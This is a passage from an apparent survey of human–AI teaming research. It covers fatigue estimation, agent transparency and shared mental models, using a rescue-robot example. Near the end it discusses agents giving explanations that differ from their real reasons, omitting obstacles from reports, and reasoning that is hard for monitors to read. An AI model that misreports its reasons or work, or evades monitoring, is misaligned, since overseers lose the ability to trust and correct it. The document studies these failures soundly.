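| 2 | Alarm | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Alarm | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 3 | No alarm | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The second alarm counts for much more than the first because fatigue tends to last. However, the model assumes that the detector's errors at different checks are unrelated. If dust makes the searcher squint for the whole search, the squinting could cause all three alarms, and a robot using this model would put the probability of fatigue at 94 per cent even though she isn't tired.

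*One size does not fit all* predicts mental workload from as little as 12 seconds of physiological data, so checks can be quick. But checking more often would not remove a lasting cause of error, such as dust.

### Choosing what to do

A partially observable Markov decision process adds actions and their consequences to the hidden Markov model. The robot cannot observe the searcher's state, so it chooses an action based on its probability p. Suppose the next room is smoky, and a wrong judgement would delay the team by 25 minutes. The robot can let her judge the room, judge it itself, or first give her a one-minute reaction test that always reveals whether she is fatigued. After the test, it assigns the room to whichever of them is more accurate.

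If she judges the room, her chance of error is 0.20 when she is alert and 0.50 when she is fatigued. The robot's chance of error is always 0.40. The table gives the expected loss in minutes, including the minute for the test.

| Probability of fatigue | Leave it to her | Robot judges | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.3 | Leave it to her |
| 0.32 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 7.6 | Leave it to her |
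| 0.77 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | Test first |
| 0.94 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.7 | Robot judges |

After one alarm, the robot should carry on as before. After two, it is unsure enough to justify a one-minute test. After three, it should take the room without testing her.

These figures cover only one room. A full decision process also counts what each action does to later choices:

`value of an action = −loss now + expected value of the best choices afterwards`

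The expectation averages over everything the robot might observe next, because each observation would change p and possibly the best action. Looking ahead makes the test more attractive, since its result would still be useful in the next room. The robot might therefore test after a single alarm, when testing is only 0.2 minutes worse than leaving the room to her. A 10-minute rest could also be worthwhile if many rooms remained, although it never would be for one room alone.

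*Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, builds a probabilistic model of how trust and workload change, fits it to experimental data, and uses it to calculate how much information the automation should show in each situation. People then used the resulting system in further experiments.

A robot can also respond by changing how it moves. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) estimates workload on an assembly task from camera images and keeps the reasons for the estimate separate from one another. If a worker increasingly hesitates when taking parts from the robot, the robot can hand them over more slowly or smoothly. If the worker keeps switching attention, a simpler sequence of steps may help more.

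### Early experiments with engagement

Some of the first closed-loop systems tried to prevent boredom. In a study by Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2000), participants performed either one or three tasks from a simple flight simulation while a computer calculated their EEG engagement index. The system used the index to decide when participants should do a task by hand and when to automate it. The study found that the system could moderate participants' engagement, and that it affected their performance and the workload they reported.

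Handing work back to the human still has some support. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator with full automation, with the automatic thrust off, and by hand. EEG readings indicated greater awareness when the pilots controlled the thrust than under full automation. The experiment compared fixed arrangements, so it did not test whether a system could choose the right moment to switch. Too much automation can also leave people slow to step in. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed.

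*Closed-loop cognitive state control* cites later studies in which automation triggered by physiological signals improved performance in supervising uncrewed vehicles and in realistic air traffic control. These results are encouraging for the loop as a whole, but newer tests have been less consistent.

### Estimating trust, workload and awareness together

A person who accepts all of an AI's suggestions may trust it, or may be too busy to check them. A system that estimates only one state can confuse the two. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025) therefore estimates all three states in one experiment. Ten people supervised the life-support equipment of a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated adviser. Each completed 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds, and the adviser gave wrong suggestions in four of them.

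The participants wore sensors that measured heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. After every trial, they filled in questionnaires about their trust, workload and awareness. The researchers built models to predict the answers from the sensor data, using only information available at the time and nothing about the person's background. To test the models on new people, they fitted each one to data from nine participants and predicted the tenth participant's answers.

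| State | Fit to everyone's data (adjusted R²) | Prediction for a person left out (Q²) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Workload | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Situation awareness | 0.85 | 0.74 |

A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the model did no better than predicting the average. The results show that a model can work for people it was not fitted to, at least on the same task. But the researchers had chosen the features using all ten participants, including the one left out, which may have inflated the scores. The same procedure still produced an adjusted R² of 0.15 when they ran it on random numbers.

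The high score for awareness needs particular care, because the model predicted how aware people said they were. Someone who missed a warning may not know it, and would then report the same awareness as someone who saw everything. A robot using such a model could have classified the searcher as fully aware while she still believed it was in room 5.

A further problem is that a system that adapts to its estimates changes the person it is measuring. *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Huertas, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same university that switched modes according to its estimates of these states. The estimates had limited accuracy, possibly because the system's models came from people who had used a system that never adapted. Huertas combined data from 14 of those people with data from 10 users of the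 adaptive system.

The best model used only people's interactions with the system, without physiological signals. Its average error in predicting trust was 8.75 points, compared with 18.19 for always guessing the middle of the scale. That baseline is easy to beat, since most people's answers may lie well away from the middle. Still, the result suggests that a robot could learn a good deal from the searcher's actions without attaching sensors to her.

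### Recent tests of adaptive systems

In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) tested a flight simulator that changed the task in response to brain signals. Its classifier had been trained to distinguish low from high workload in EEG recordings of six pilots, and had been right 78 per cent of the time on other trials by the same pilots.

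Fifteen Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots then trained in two ways, each with five two-minute flights. In one, the flights became steadily harder, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. In the other, the first flight was of medium difficulty, and each later flight was one level easier if the classifier had detected high workload or one level harder if it had detected low workload.

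The two kinds of training did not differ significantly in flight performance, workload, engagement or simulator sickness. For five of the pilots, the classifier gave the same output on every flight, so it was not tracking their workload. One likely reason is that a listening task had raised the workload of the six original pilots, whereas poor visibility raised that of the new pilots. The classifier may have learned to recognise the effort of listening. The study is therefore better evidence against using this classifier on new people and tasks than against adaptation in general.

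None of the pilots noticed that the training was adapting to them. When the researchers explained the difference, 10 of the 15 preferred the adaptive version, partly because its order was less predictable. They might have liked a random order just as much, and van Weelden and colleagues recommend including one in future studies.

Wen and colleagues compared an adaptive guidance system with a baseline and a random condition. Eight licensed pilots completed a pre-flight checklist in virtual reality while a near-infrared sensor measured blood flow at the front of the brain. Microsoft's Phi-3 language model used these measurements and 28 rules to choose the guidance. An overloaded pilot saw mainly a ghostly hand pointing at the next control, while a pilot with too little to do also received sound, text and more detail. Pilots finished faster and were more often at a suitable level of load with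 this system than in the other two conditions. The load result presumably relied on the same measurements that steered the guidance, so the shorter times are stronger evidence, though they come from only eight people.

People may also be able to adjust a task themselves. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), a system set the difficulty of a training game from eye movements and other physiological data. Participants reported no significant difference in workload between this version and one in which they chose the difficulty.

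Vogl and colleagues tested how automation should respond to an estimate of a pilot's workload. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four jobs at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. When predicted workload became too high, the automation could take over one of the jobs. In some sessions it did so automatically, and in others it suggested the change and the pilot decided.

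Asking first had a large effect on how well pilots understood the situation (η² = 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1) and also improved their trust (η² = 0.34). The searcher would likewise learn about the new plan if the robot asked before taking over the smoky rooms. Otherwise, she might walk into one that it was already searching.

Vogl and colleagues triggered the automation with a computer model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of jobs and predicted the score five seconds ahead. They did this because they considered triggering it with physiological signals not yet feasible. The model allowed a clean test of the handovers, but it would give a rested pilot and an exhausted one the same score.

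### Driver monitoring

Many people already drive with a fatigue detector. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required a drowsiness and attention warning in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024, and an advanced distraction warning since July 2026.

The drowsiness system has to work at speeds above 70 kilometres an hour. It must warn drivers who reach level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, meaning they are sleepy and need some effort to stay awake. It can estimate this from steering, without a camera. The distraction system follows the driver's gaze. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, it must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is six seconds.

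The distraction rule partly avoids the need to infer the driver's mental state, because looking down for 3.5 seconds is dangerous whatever the driver is thinking. But it misses drivers who look at the road while their minds are elsewhere. Neither rule requires the car to take control. A warning is a fairly mild response to uncertain evidence, but a driver who gets many false warnings may learn to ignore them or switch the system off.

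The regulation also bars the systems from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what they need for the warning. They must delete data immediately after processing, and nobody may give third parties access to it. A haulage company therefore cannot use these compulsory systems to record how often each driver yawns. If it installs a separate camera, the general rules on personal data and AI apply instead.

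### Objections to monitoring people at work

People differ so much that one threshold will not suit everybody. In *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control*, 11 participants rated the workload of the same set of tasks, and their scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. The usual response is to calibrate the system for each person. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest a short recording before use, which would at least give the robot a baseline for the searcher's eyes and voice when she is rested, but a rescue team may not have time to make one.

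Laboratory results may also not apply to tired people at work. The aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study had slept for 7.6 hours on average and scored 2.58 on the Karolinska scale, far below the level at which a car must give a warning. Van Weelden and colleagues found no relation between fatigue and flight performance, possibly because their sessions were too short to tire anyone. Physiological signals also drift over time, and Singh, Chanel and Roy (2021), in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, point out that researchers seldom allow for this when they test classifiers. A model trained and tested on the same session may therefore be less accurate a week later than it was in testing. Longer trials with tired people doing their normal work could address these problems, but they are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

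Unlike the other objections, surveillance becomes a greater concern as detectors become more accurate. The spacecraft study cites research in which construction workers were reluctant to wear sensors because managers might see their data. The spacecraft study's own models did almost as well without background information such as sleep quality and experience, so a system could collect less personal data. But the models still need heartbeat and eye-movement data, which an employer could link to a worker by checking who was wearing the sensors.

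Workers who expect consequences may also try to appear alert. If the searcher thinks that the commander will send her home after two alarms, she has a reason to keep her eyes wide open and answer the radio quickly even when she is exhausted. The robot would then lose information about her when that information matters most. Keeping the estimate on the robot, deleting it after the search and using it only to offer help would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because the commander has a good reason to want to know whether somebody working under a damaged ceiling is too tired to be safe.

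### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover fatigue detection. The Act's introductory text says that emotions include happiness, anger and embarrassment but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

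The robot may therefore estimate whether the searcher is tired. It may also detect that she has raised her voice, because the introductory text does not count simply detecting an obvious expression as inferring an emotion. If it infers from her raised voice that she is afraid, its operator would have to rely on the safety exception. That seems reasonable during a search of a damaged building but would be much harder to justify in an office. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work.

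How the Act treats workload and engagement is less clear, because its introductory text does not mention either as an emotion or a physical state. Measuring how many jobs somebody is doing at once is hardly detecting an emotion, but measuring engagement by detecting boredom or frustration comes much closer.

A system that falls outside the ban may still face strict requirements. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. A robot that reassigns rooms when a rescuer looks tired could fall into this category, even though its only purpose is to decide who searches the next room.

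## How an AI shows its own goals, reasoning and status

The robot has to judge the searcher's condition from indirect signs such as her voice and eyelids, but its designers can make it show her its goals and plans directly. Agent transparency is how far an AI system lets people see its goals, reasoning and expectations. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what such a display should contain in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. Many later experiments have used the model.

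### The three levels of the SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, understanding and projection) to what a person needs to know about an agent. It also draws on Rao and Georgeff's BDI design, in which an agent acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions, so a person needs to know these to follow its behaviour.

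The third source is Lee's work on trust in automation, which recommends showing a system's purpose, process and performance, along with their history. The operator of an unmanned vehicle, for example, should know that the vehicle is looking for threats along a route (purpose), whether its software identifies threats or only monitors an area (process), and in what terrain it is unreliable (performance).

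Suppose the searcher wears a small screen on her wrist. Here is what it could show while the robot stands at door 4.

| Level | Content | On the searcher's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | Stopped at door 4, battery at 60 per cent. Goal: clear all six rooms. Plan: wait, then search room 4 |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Door 4 is jammed, and the robot cannot open it. Clearing rooms in order has priority over going on to room 5 |
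| 3 | Expected outcomes and uncertainty | Room 4 will take 5 to 10 minutes once the door is open. The robot has no readings from behind the door |

Level 1 would correct her belief that the robot is in room 5, but she might still think it was waiting for the dust to settle. She would learn from level 2 that the door needs opening, and level 3 would help her decide whether to finish with the rubble first.

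In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. The SAT levels are more independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. If the gas sensor raised an alarm, the searcher would need to know that the robot was leaving and how long the corridor would stay safe, but could check the readings behind the alarm later.

Showing an agent's goals, reasoning and status is meant to help people rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. More transparency should therefore lower people's trust in an unreliable agent.

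The format matters too, because people misjudge probabilities, especially extreme ones. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds rise about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges, such as "5 to 10 minutes", and graphics. They describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and more or less opaque depending on how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

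### Transparency in both directions

An agent may plan around a constraint that no longer applies. Suppose the commander has told the searcher that the rooms no longer have to be cleared in order. If she sees on her screen that the robot is still waiting to clear them in order, she can tell it to go on to room 5. Without this level 2 information, she would not know that the robot needed correcting.

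*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to two-way communication. In this "Dynamic SAT" model, the human and agent share their goals, reasoning and expectations, and keep each other informed about their parts of a shared task. The agent's three levels also affect one another. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what the agent expects, and when an expectation fails, the agent plans again. The human can intervene in the agent's decision process, but the agent can only give the human information to consider.

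An agent can also show what it believes about the person. Lyons proposed this in 2013, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The robot would display who it thinks is responsible for each task, and how tired or overloaded it thinks the searcher is. If it mistook her squinting from dust for fatigue, she could correct it before it took the smoky rooms away from her.

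Exchanging information takes attention away from other work. In one experiment, participants found robots that both gave and requested information more likeable and intelligent than less interactive ones, but missed more targets while working with the more interactive robots.

### Directing unmanned vehicles

The clearest evidence for transparency comes from IMPACT, a US military project on managing several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants chose between two plans for each mission. An AI planner recommended one, but outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong in three of every eight missions. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

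The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's review. The last column combines them, given that the planner was right in five of eight missions.

| What the planner showed | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the basic plan did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been correct in 63 per cent of missions. Seeing the planner's reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad plans. A note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" probably prompted people to check the recommendation against what they knew. Neither workload nor response time increased.

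Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied a similar base-defence task and separated predicted outcomes from uncertainty. Participants again performed best when they saw all the information, and their workload did not rise. But this time they took significantly longer to respond, presumably because they had more to read.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

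These experiments measured people's decisions, which might improve even if people understand the agent no better. Selkowitz and colleagues tested understanding directly, using a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while following the robot's activities on a display made mostly of icons. Each participant used four versions of the display: a basic one, one that added the robot's main reason for acting, one that also added its predictions, and one that also added its uncertainty. Participants answered questions that tested what they knew about the robot, in the style of SAGAT, the pause-and-ask method that Kolb and Feigh also used.

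Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next actions better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons than when it showed the reasons without the predictions. The effects were fairly small (η² of about 0.06). Participants' knowledge of the robot's current state and their workload were similar across all four displays.

Oddly, adding the reason alone did not significantly improve participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning. A reason such as "save time" may mean little to people until they can see what the robot expects to gain or lose. If so, the SAT levels match Endsley's less closely than the model suggests.

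Information about uncertainty did not help further in this experiment, although it had helped in both IMPACT studies. This may be because IMPACT participants had to decide whether to overrule the agent and could use the information to do so, while the squad robot's observers had no such decision to make.

### Ship navigators and comprehension time

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and grounding. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers had developed the display with other navigators, according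 to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but with greater transparency it did not reduce their understanding of the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when it also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about using displays that show reasoning where time is critical.

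Tambe's rule for deciding whether a message is worth sending also applies to the time it takes to read one. Suppose the searcher needs 15 seconds to read why the robot has chosen a room, and the explanation changes her decision one time in ten, saving five minutes when it does. Reading it saves 30 seconds on average, which is more than the 15 seconds it takes. If she had ten seconds to get out of the way of a falling beam, the robot should show her only which way to move.

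### When transparency did not help

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was. People who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the information's age removed this benefit, possibly because people did not know what to conclude from fog reported an hour ago.

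The group with the fewest wrong acceptances reported the least trust in RoboLeader, and the group that saw the age of the report trusted RoboLeader most. A designer who chose between these displays by trust ratings would have chosen the wrong one.

In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. RoboLeader's explanations helped little, and they appeared to harm the performance of people prone to complacency. The explanations may have helped little because participants could already judge both routes.

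Bhaskara's review contains other disappointing results. In a route-planning task, people used more fuel when the display added predicted consequences to the agent's reasoning. Usability ratings also conflicted. People in Mercado and colleagues' experiment rated the display as more usable when it included the agent's reasoning, while those in Wright and colleagues' study rated it as less usable.

Bhaskara also identifies a gap in the argument that a transparent display improves people's decisions by giving them an accurate mental model of the agent. Of the five studies in the review, only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness, and none tested whether mental models had improved.

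Later experiments have partly filled this gap. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of which measured awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two experiments found a higher workload. The result can depend on how awareness is measured. One study found a benefit when it tested people's knowledge but none when they rated their own awareness. Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, such as students.

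Skraaning and Jamieson ran a series of experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Operators responded faster when the interface showed the automation's activity next to the pump or valve it was controlling and also included dedicated displays and spoken messages. When an agent ran the start-up of a whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, operators' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the process. The type of automation also differed, so the separate screens may not have caused this. Still, the result is a reason not to give the searcher a wrist screen that keeps her eyes off the ceiling.

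### Agents that change their plans

The agents in these experiments worked in fairly fixed ways, and a person could learn what each display meant. An agent built on a language model can rewrite its plan many times during a task. In March 2026, Lou and colleagues argued that this undermines a basic assumption about teams, that people who keep exchanging information will come to understand the situation the same way.

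Suppose a language model controls the robot, and the searcher reads on her screen that it will search room 4 next. The robot then detects a noise and goes to room 5 instead, where it finds a hole in the wall and continues into room 6. Each decision is reasonable and the screen is always correct, but if the searcher last looked at it five minutes ago, she will go to the wrong door. The display would be more useful if it also highlighted what had changed since she last looked, and why.

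Lou and colleagues propose assessing *projection congruence*, which is how far human and AI expect the same future and give the same weight to competing goals. They do not settle on a measure, but one simple option is to add up the probability that both assign to each outcome. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the robot will go to room 4 next and a 0.2 chance that it will go to room 5. The robot's own probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The overlap is

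`min(0.8, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5`

where 1 would mean identical expectations. A high score would still not guarantee agreement about goals. Both might expect the robot to choose room 5, she because it heard a voice there and the robot because the room is close and its battery is low. They would then disagree as soon as the voice came from farther away.

People can also agree with an agent about the current situation while losing control of how it does its work, which Lou and colleagues call *oversight decoupling*. For example, the robot might correctly report which rooms it has scanned, but have started scanning them from the doorway to save time. Lou and colleagues suggest that an agent should need new approval before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. Their argument is conceptual, so how often such failures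 occur and how well approvals prevent them are still open questions.

### The status of an AI agent

A software agent has no obvious equivalent of fatigue or stress, but its current condition still affects what a teammate should do. One condition that seems particularly important arises because a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the software around the model may remove or shorten the oldest messages.

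| Status | Example | How it may look to a teammate | What the teammate could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The floor plan is missing | The agent is working, or has finished | Supply the floor plan |
| Waiting | The agent needs approval to enter room 6 | The agent has gone quiet | Approve or refuse |
| Uncertain | Two sensors disagree about room 5 | The agent gives a confident answer | Check the room |
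| Out of working memory | An early warning about the ceiling has dropped out | The agent is working normally | Repeat the warning |

In each case, the teammate can easily help but may not notice the need. Status belongs to level 1 of the SAT model. Chen and colleagues also wanted an agent to report what information it lacked. Their example is a robot that must cross an area without knowing where it could take cover from enemy fire.

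Current agents do not always share information that their partners need. In Juneja and colleagues' simulated house, withholding such information was one of the main mistakes that led agents to fail.

Failing to report an obstacle can do more harm than the robot's silence at door 4. That silence wasted time, but the searcher would eventually have found the robot there. If an agent's final report omitted that it could not get into room 4, the searcher might leave the building believing that they had searched every room. In the theory of joint intentions, a team member has a duty to share such a discovery.

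A designer could instruct the agent to mention every obstacle in its report. An ordinary program could also record every missing file and failed command, and attach the list to the report. This would catch many blocked tasks. A similar program could show when the agent was waiting or how full its working memory was.

Uncertainty is harder to record this way because it usually has to come from the model's own estimates. Models greatly overestimated their success in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks. A level 3 display based on such estimates would make people overconfident too.

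### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Level 2 of the SAT model is useful only if the displayed reasons are the ones that drive the agent's behaviour. Researchers could ensure this in the experiments with simulated agents. Bhaskara notes that in Mercado and colleagues' study, the information supporting the planner's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The benefits Mercado and colleagues found may therefore not extend to an agent whose explanations are sometimes false.

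A BDI robot can display the stored intention that controls its motors. When a language model explains a decision, it generates more text, which may not describe the process that produced the decision. Lou and colleagues warn that such explanations can be fluent and coherent but poorly grounded in evidence.

Developers can test a stated reason by changing the circumstance it refers to. Suppose a robot with a low battery refuses to enter a room and gives gas as the reason. In a simulation of the same situation, it refuses in 90 of 100 runs. When the developers set the gas reading to normal, it still refuses in 85, so the gas reading has little effect on its decision. When they restore the original gas reading and charge the battery fully, it refuses in only 10. The low battery was therefore the main cause, although the robot didn't mention it.

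This kind of test needs many runs, and developers have to think of testing the battery. It can also mislead when either of two causes would be enough. If gas and a low battery are both present, and either alone would make the robot refuse, removing just one would change nothing, so both would wrongly appear irrelevant.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people something to check besides the explanation afterwards. But a model that behaves better may still have reasoning that is harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. If the written reasoning leaves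 out a factor behind a decision, a display that summarises this reasoning will omit it too.

A false reason can leave a teammate worse off than no reason. If the searcher wrongly believes that gas is keeping the robot out of room 5, she may spend ten minutes ventilating the room and then wait for a robot that still won't go in. She can partly protect herself by treating the robot's explanation as a prediction that it will enter once the gas clears. If the gas reading returns to normal and the robot stays outside, she should stop relying on that explanation and ask what else is keeping it out.

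## Whether accurate and shared teammate models improve performance

A searcher who checks a robot's explanation against what the robot does next is testing her own model of it. To find out whether better models improve teamwork, researchers have to score the models separately from the team's results, which are usually easier to score.

### Freezes, probes and concept maps

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's SAGAT, which Kolb and Feigh used in their cooking game. The experimenter pauses the simulation without warning, hides the displays, asks questions and scores the answers against the simulation's records. For example, if the search were a training exercise in a simulator, an instructor might freeze it while the robot stands at door 4.

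| Level | Question | Searcher's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Can you hear the robot's motors? | No | No |
| Understanding | Why not? | It is in room 5 | It is waiting at door 4 |
| Projection | Which rooms will be clear when you leave room 3? | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |

She gets one answer right out of three, though she might have rated her own awareness highly.

Events in a real building can't be frozen, and a freeze also interrupts the task. A real-time probe is a single question that the person answers while working. For example, the instructor could ask over the radio which room the robot is in, and record the answer and how long it took. This keeps the exercise going but gives a busy person one more thing to do.

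Both methods can change what they measure. Andrews and colleagues point out that a question directs attention to things the person may not have considered. If the instructor asked about door 4, the searcher would probably go and look at it. Researchers also measure only what they think to ask about, so they may miss an unusual misunderstanding.

Concept maps measure the more lasting mental models. Participants typically rate how closely each pair of concepts is related, and a program turns the ratings into a network of links. Eight concepts, such as "robot stops", "jammed door" and "room finished", make 28 pairs to rate. Suppose the searcher's network has ten links, a network built from the robot's plan library has eight, and six links appear in both. The two networks contain 12 different links in total, so their overlap is 6 / 12 = 0.5. The searcher might link "robot stops" only to "room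 finished", while the robot's plans also link it to "jammed door". The score gives that missing link the same weight as any other difference, even though it caused the trouble in the corridor.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two teammates can agree and both be wrong. Suppose pair A answers ten questions about the building and each other. They give the same answer to nine, but only five of those answers are right. On the tenth, they make different mistakes. In pair B, each member gets two questions wrong, but not the same two.

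| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same answer (similarity) | 9 | 6 |
| Questions each member gets right (accuracy) | 5 | 8 |
| Questions at least one member gets right | 5 | 10 |

By similarity alone, pair A is the better team. But pair B could answer every question correctly if its members knew whom to ask.

Teammates' models only need to be similar where any convention will do as long as both follow it, such as which side of the corridor to keep to, but accuracy matters when there is a right answer. Andrews and colleagues argue that an AI teammate creates more cases with a right answer, because much of its behaviour is fixed and the person has to learn it. For example, if the robot always stops at jammed doors without sending a message, a searcher who expects a message is wrong, and it does not help her that a colleague expects one too.

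Not every member needs to know everything, so some measures of team knowledge take roles into account. One tests each member only on their own job, and another tests them on their teammates' jobs. Andrews and colleagues describe research by Nancy Cooke in which teams often became less specialised over time and learned more about one another's roles, and those that learned more performed better.

### Putting the same questions to an AI

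Comparing a person's model with an AI's requires measuring both. Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no study had yet collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. A robot that stores its beliefs as logical statements can print them out, but neural networks have no such list, and explaining their predictions was still largely an unsolved problem.

Language models have made it easy to ask a robot about its teammates, but the robot can answer correctly without using that information to choose its actions. For example, its language model might correctly say that the searcher is in room 3 while a separate navigation program chooses the next room from a map that does not show her. Juneja and colleagues' agents did much better on questions about their partners than on the hard tasks, which suggests that the problem is not limited to robots with separate programs.

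Experimenters can check this the same way they check a robot's stated reasons, by changing only the searcher's location in a simulation and seeing whether the robot acts differently. With software, unlike with people, they can also question a saved copy of the agent while the original carries on, so the questions do not affect the task.

### Correlations in human teams

Most of the evidence on performance comes from all-human teams. In 2010, Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of *team cognition*, which covers shared mental models and *transactive memory*, in which members specialise and know who knows what. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies. After they corrected for unreliable measurements, team cognition correlated at 0.35 with performance and 0.38 with teamwork behaviour such as planning and coordination.

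A correlation of 0.35 is useful but moderate. If team cognition and performance both follow a normal distribution, about 61 of every 100 teams with above-average cognition would also perform above average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues estimated that the correlation lies between 0.16 and 0.55 in 80 per cent of cases.

Part of the relationship between team cognition and performance overlaps with other qualities of good teams. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 12 per cent of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 17 per cent, a gain of five percentage points, compared with seven in the 2010 analysis.

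Knowledge about the team had a somewhat stronger correlation with performance than knowledge about the task (0.36 and 0.30). This is mildly encouraging for teammate models, which are a form of knowledge about the team. Other comparisons have been less stable. Shared mental models had a stronger correlation with performance than transactive memory in 2017 (0.39 and 0.29), but a weaker one in 2010 (0.32 and 0.44). These results are therefore weak grounds for concluding that a robot and a searcher need the same knowledge more than they need to know what the other knows.

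*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) found that the relationship between team cognition and performance ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team. It was strongest in teams whose members differed in social characteristics such as gender or culture (0.42) and in teams that depended heavily on outsiders (0.41). Niler and colleagues conclude that team cognition matters most when a team has few other supports for performance, such as a clear leader or a shared workplace where people notice one another's mistakes.

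By this reasoning, good teammate models should be especially valuable in the dusty corridor, where the searcher and the robot can rarely see each other. But the result comes from human teams, and it does not independently confirm the overall figure of 0.35. Both analyses used 107 performance results and nearly the same number of teams, so they evidently drew on much the same studies.

These correlations do not show that team cognition causes good performance. Experience could improve both, and members of a team that is doing well may have more time to learn about one another. Niler and colleagues note that earlier work found a weaker relationship in experiments than in other studies. This could be because other causes explain some of the correlation, or because teams in experiments have less time to develop shared knowledge.

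### From similar models to better results

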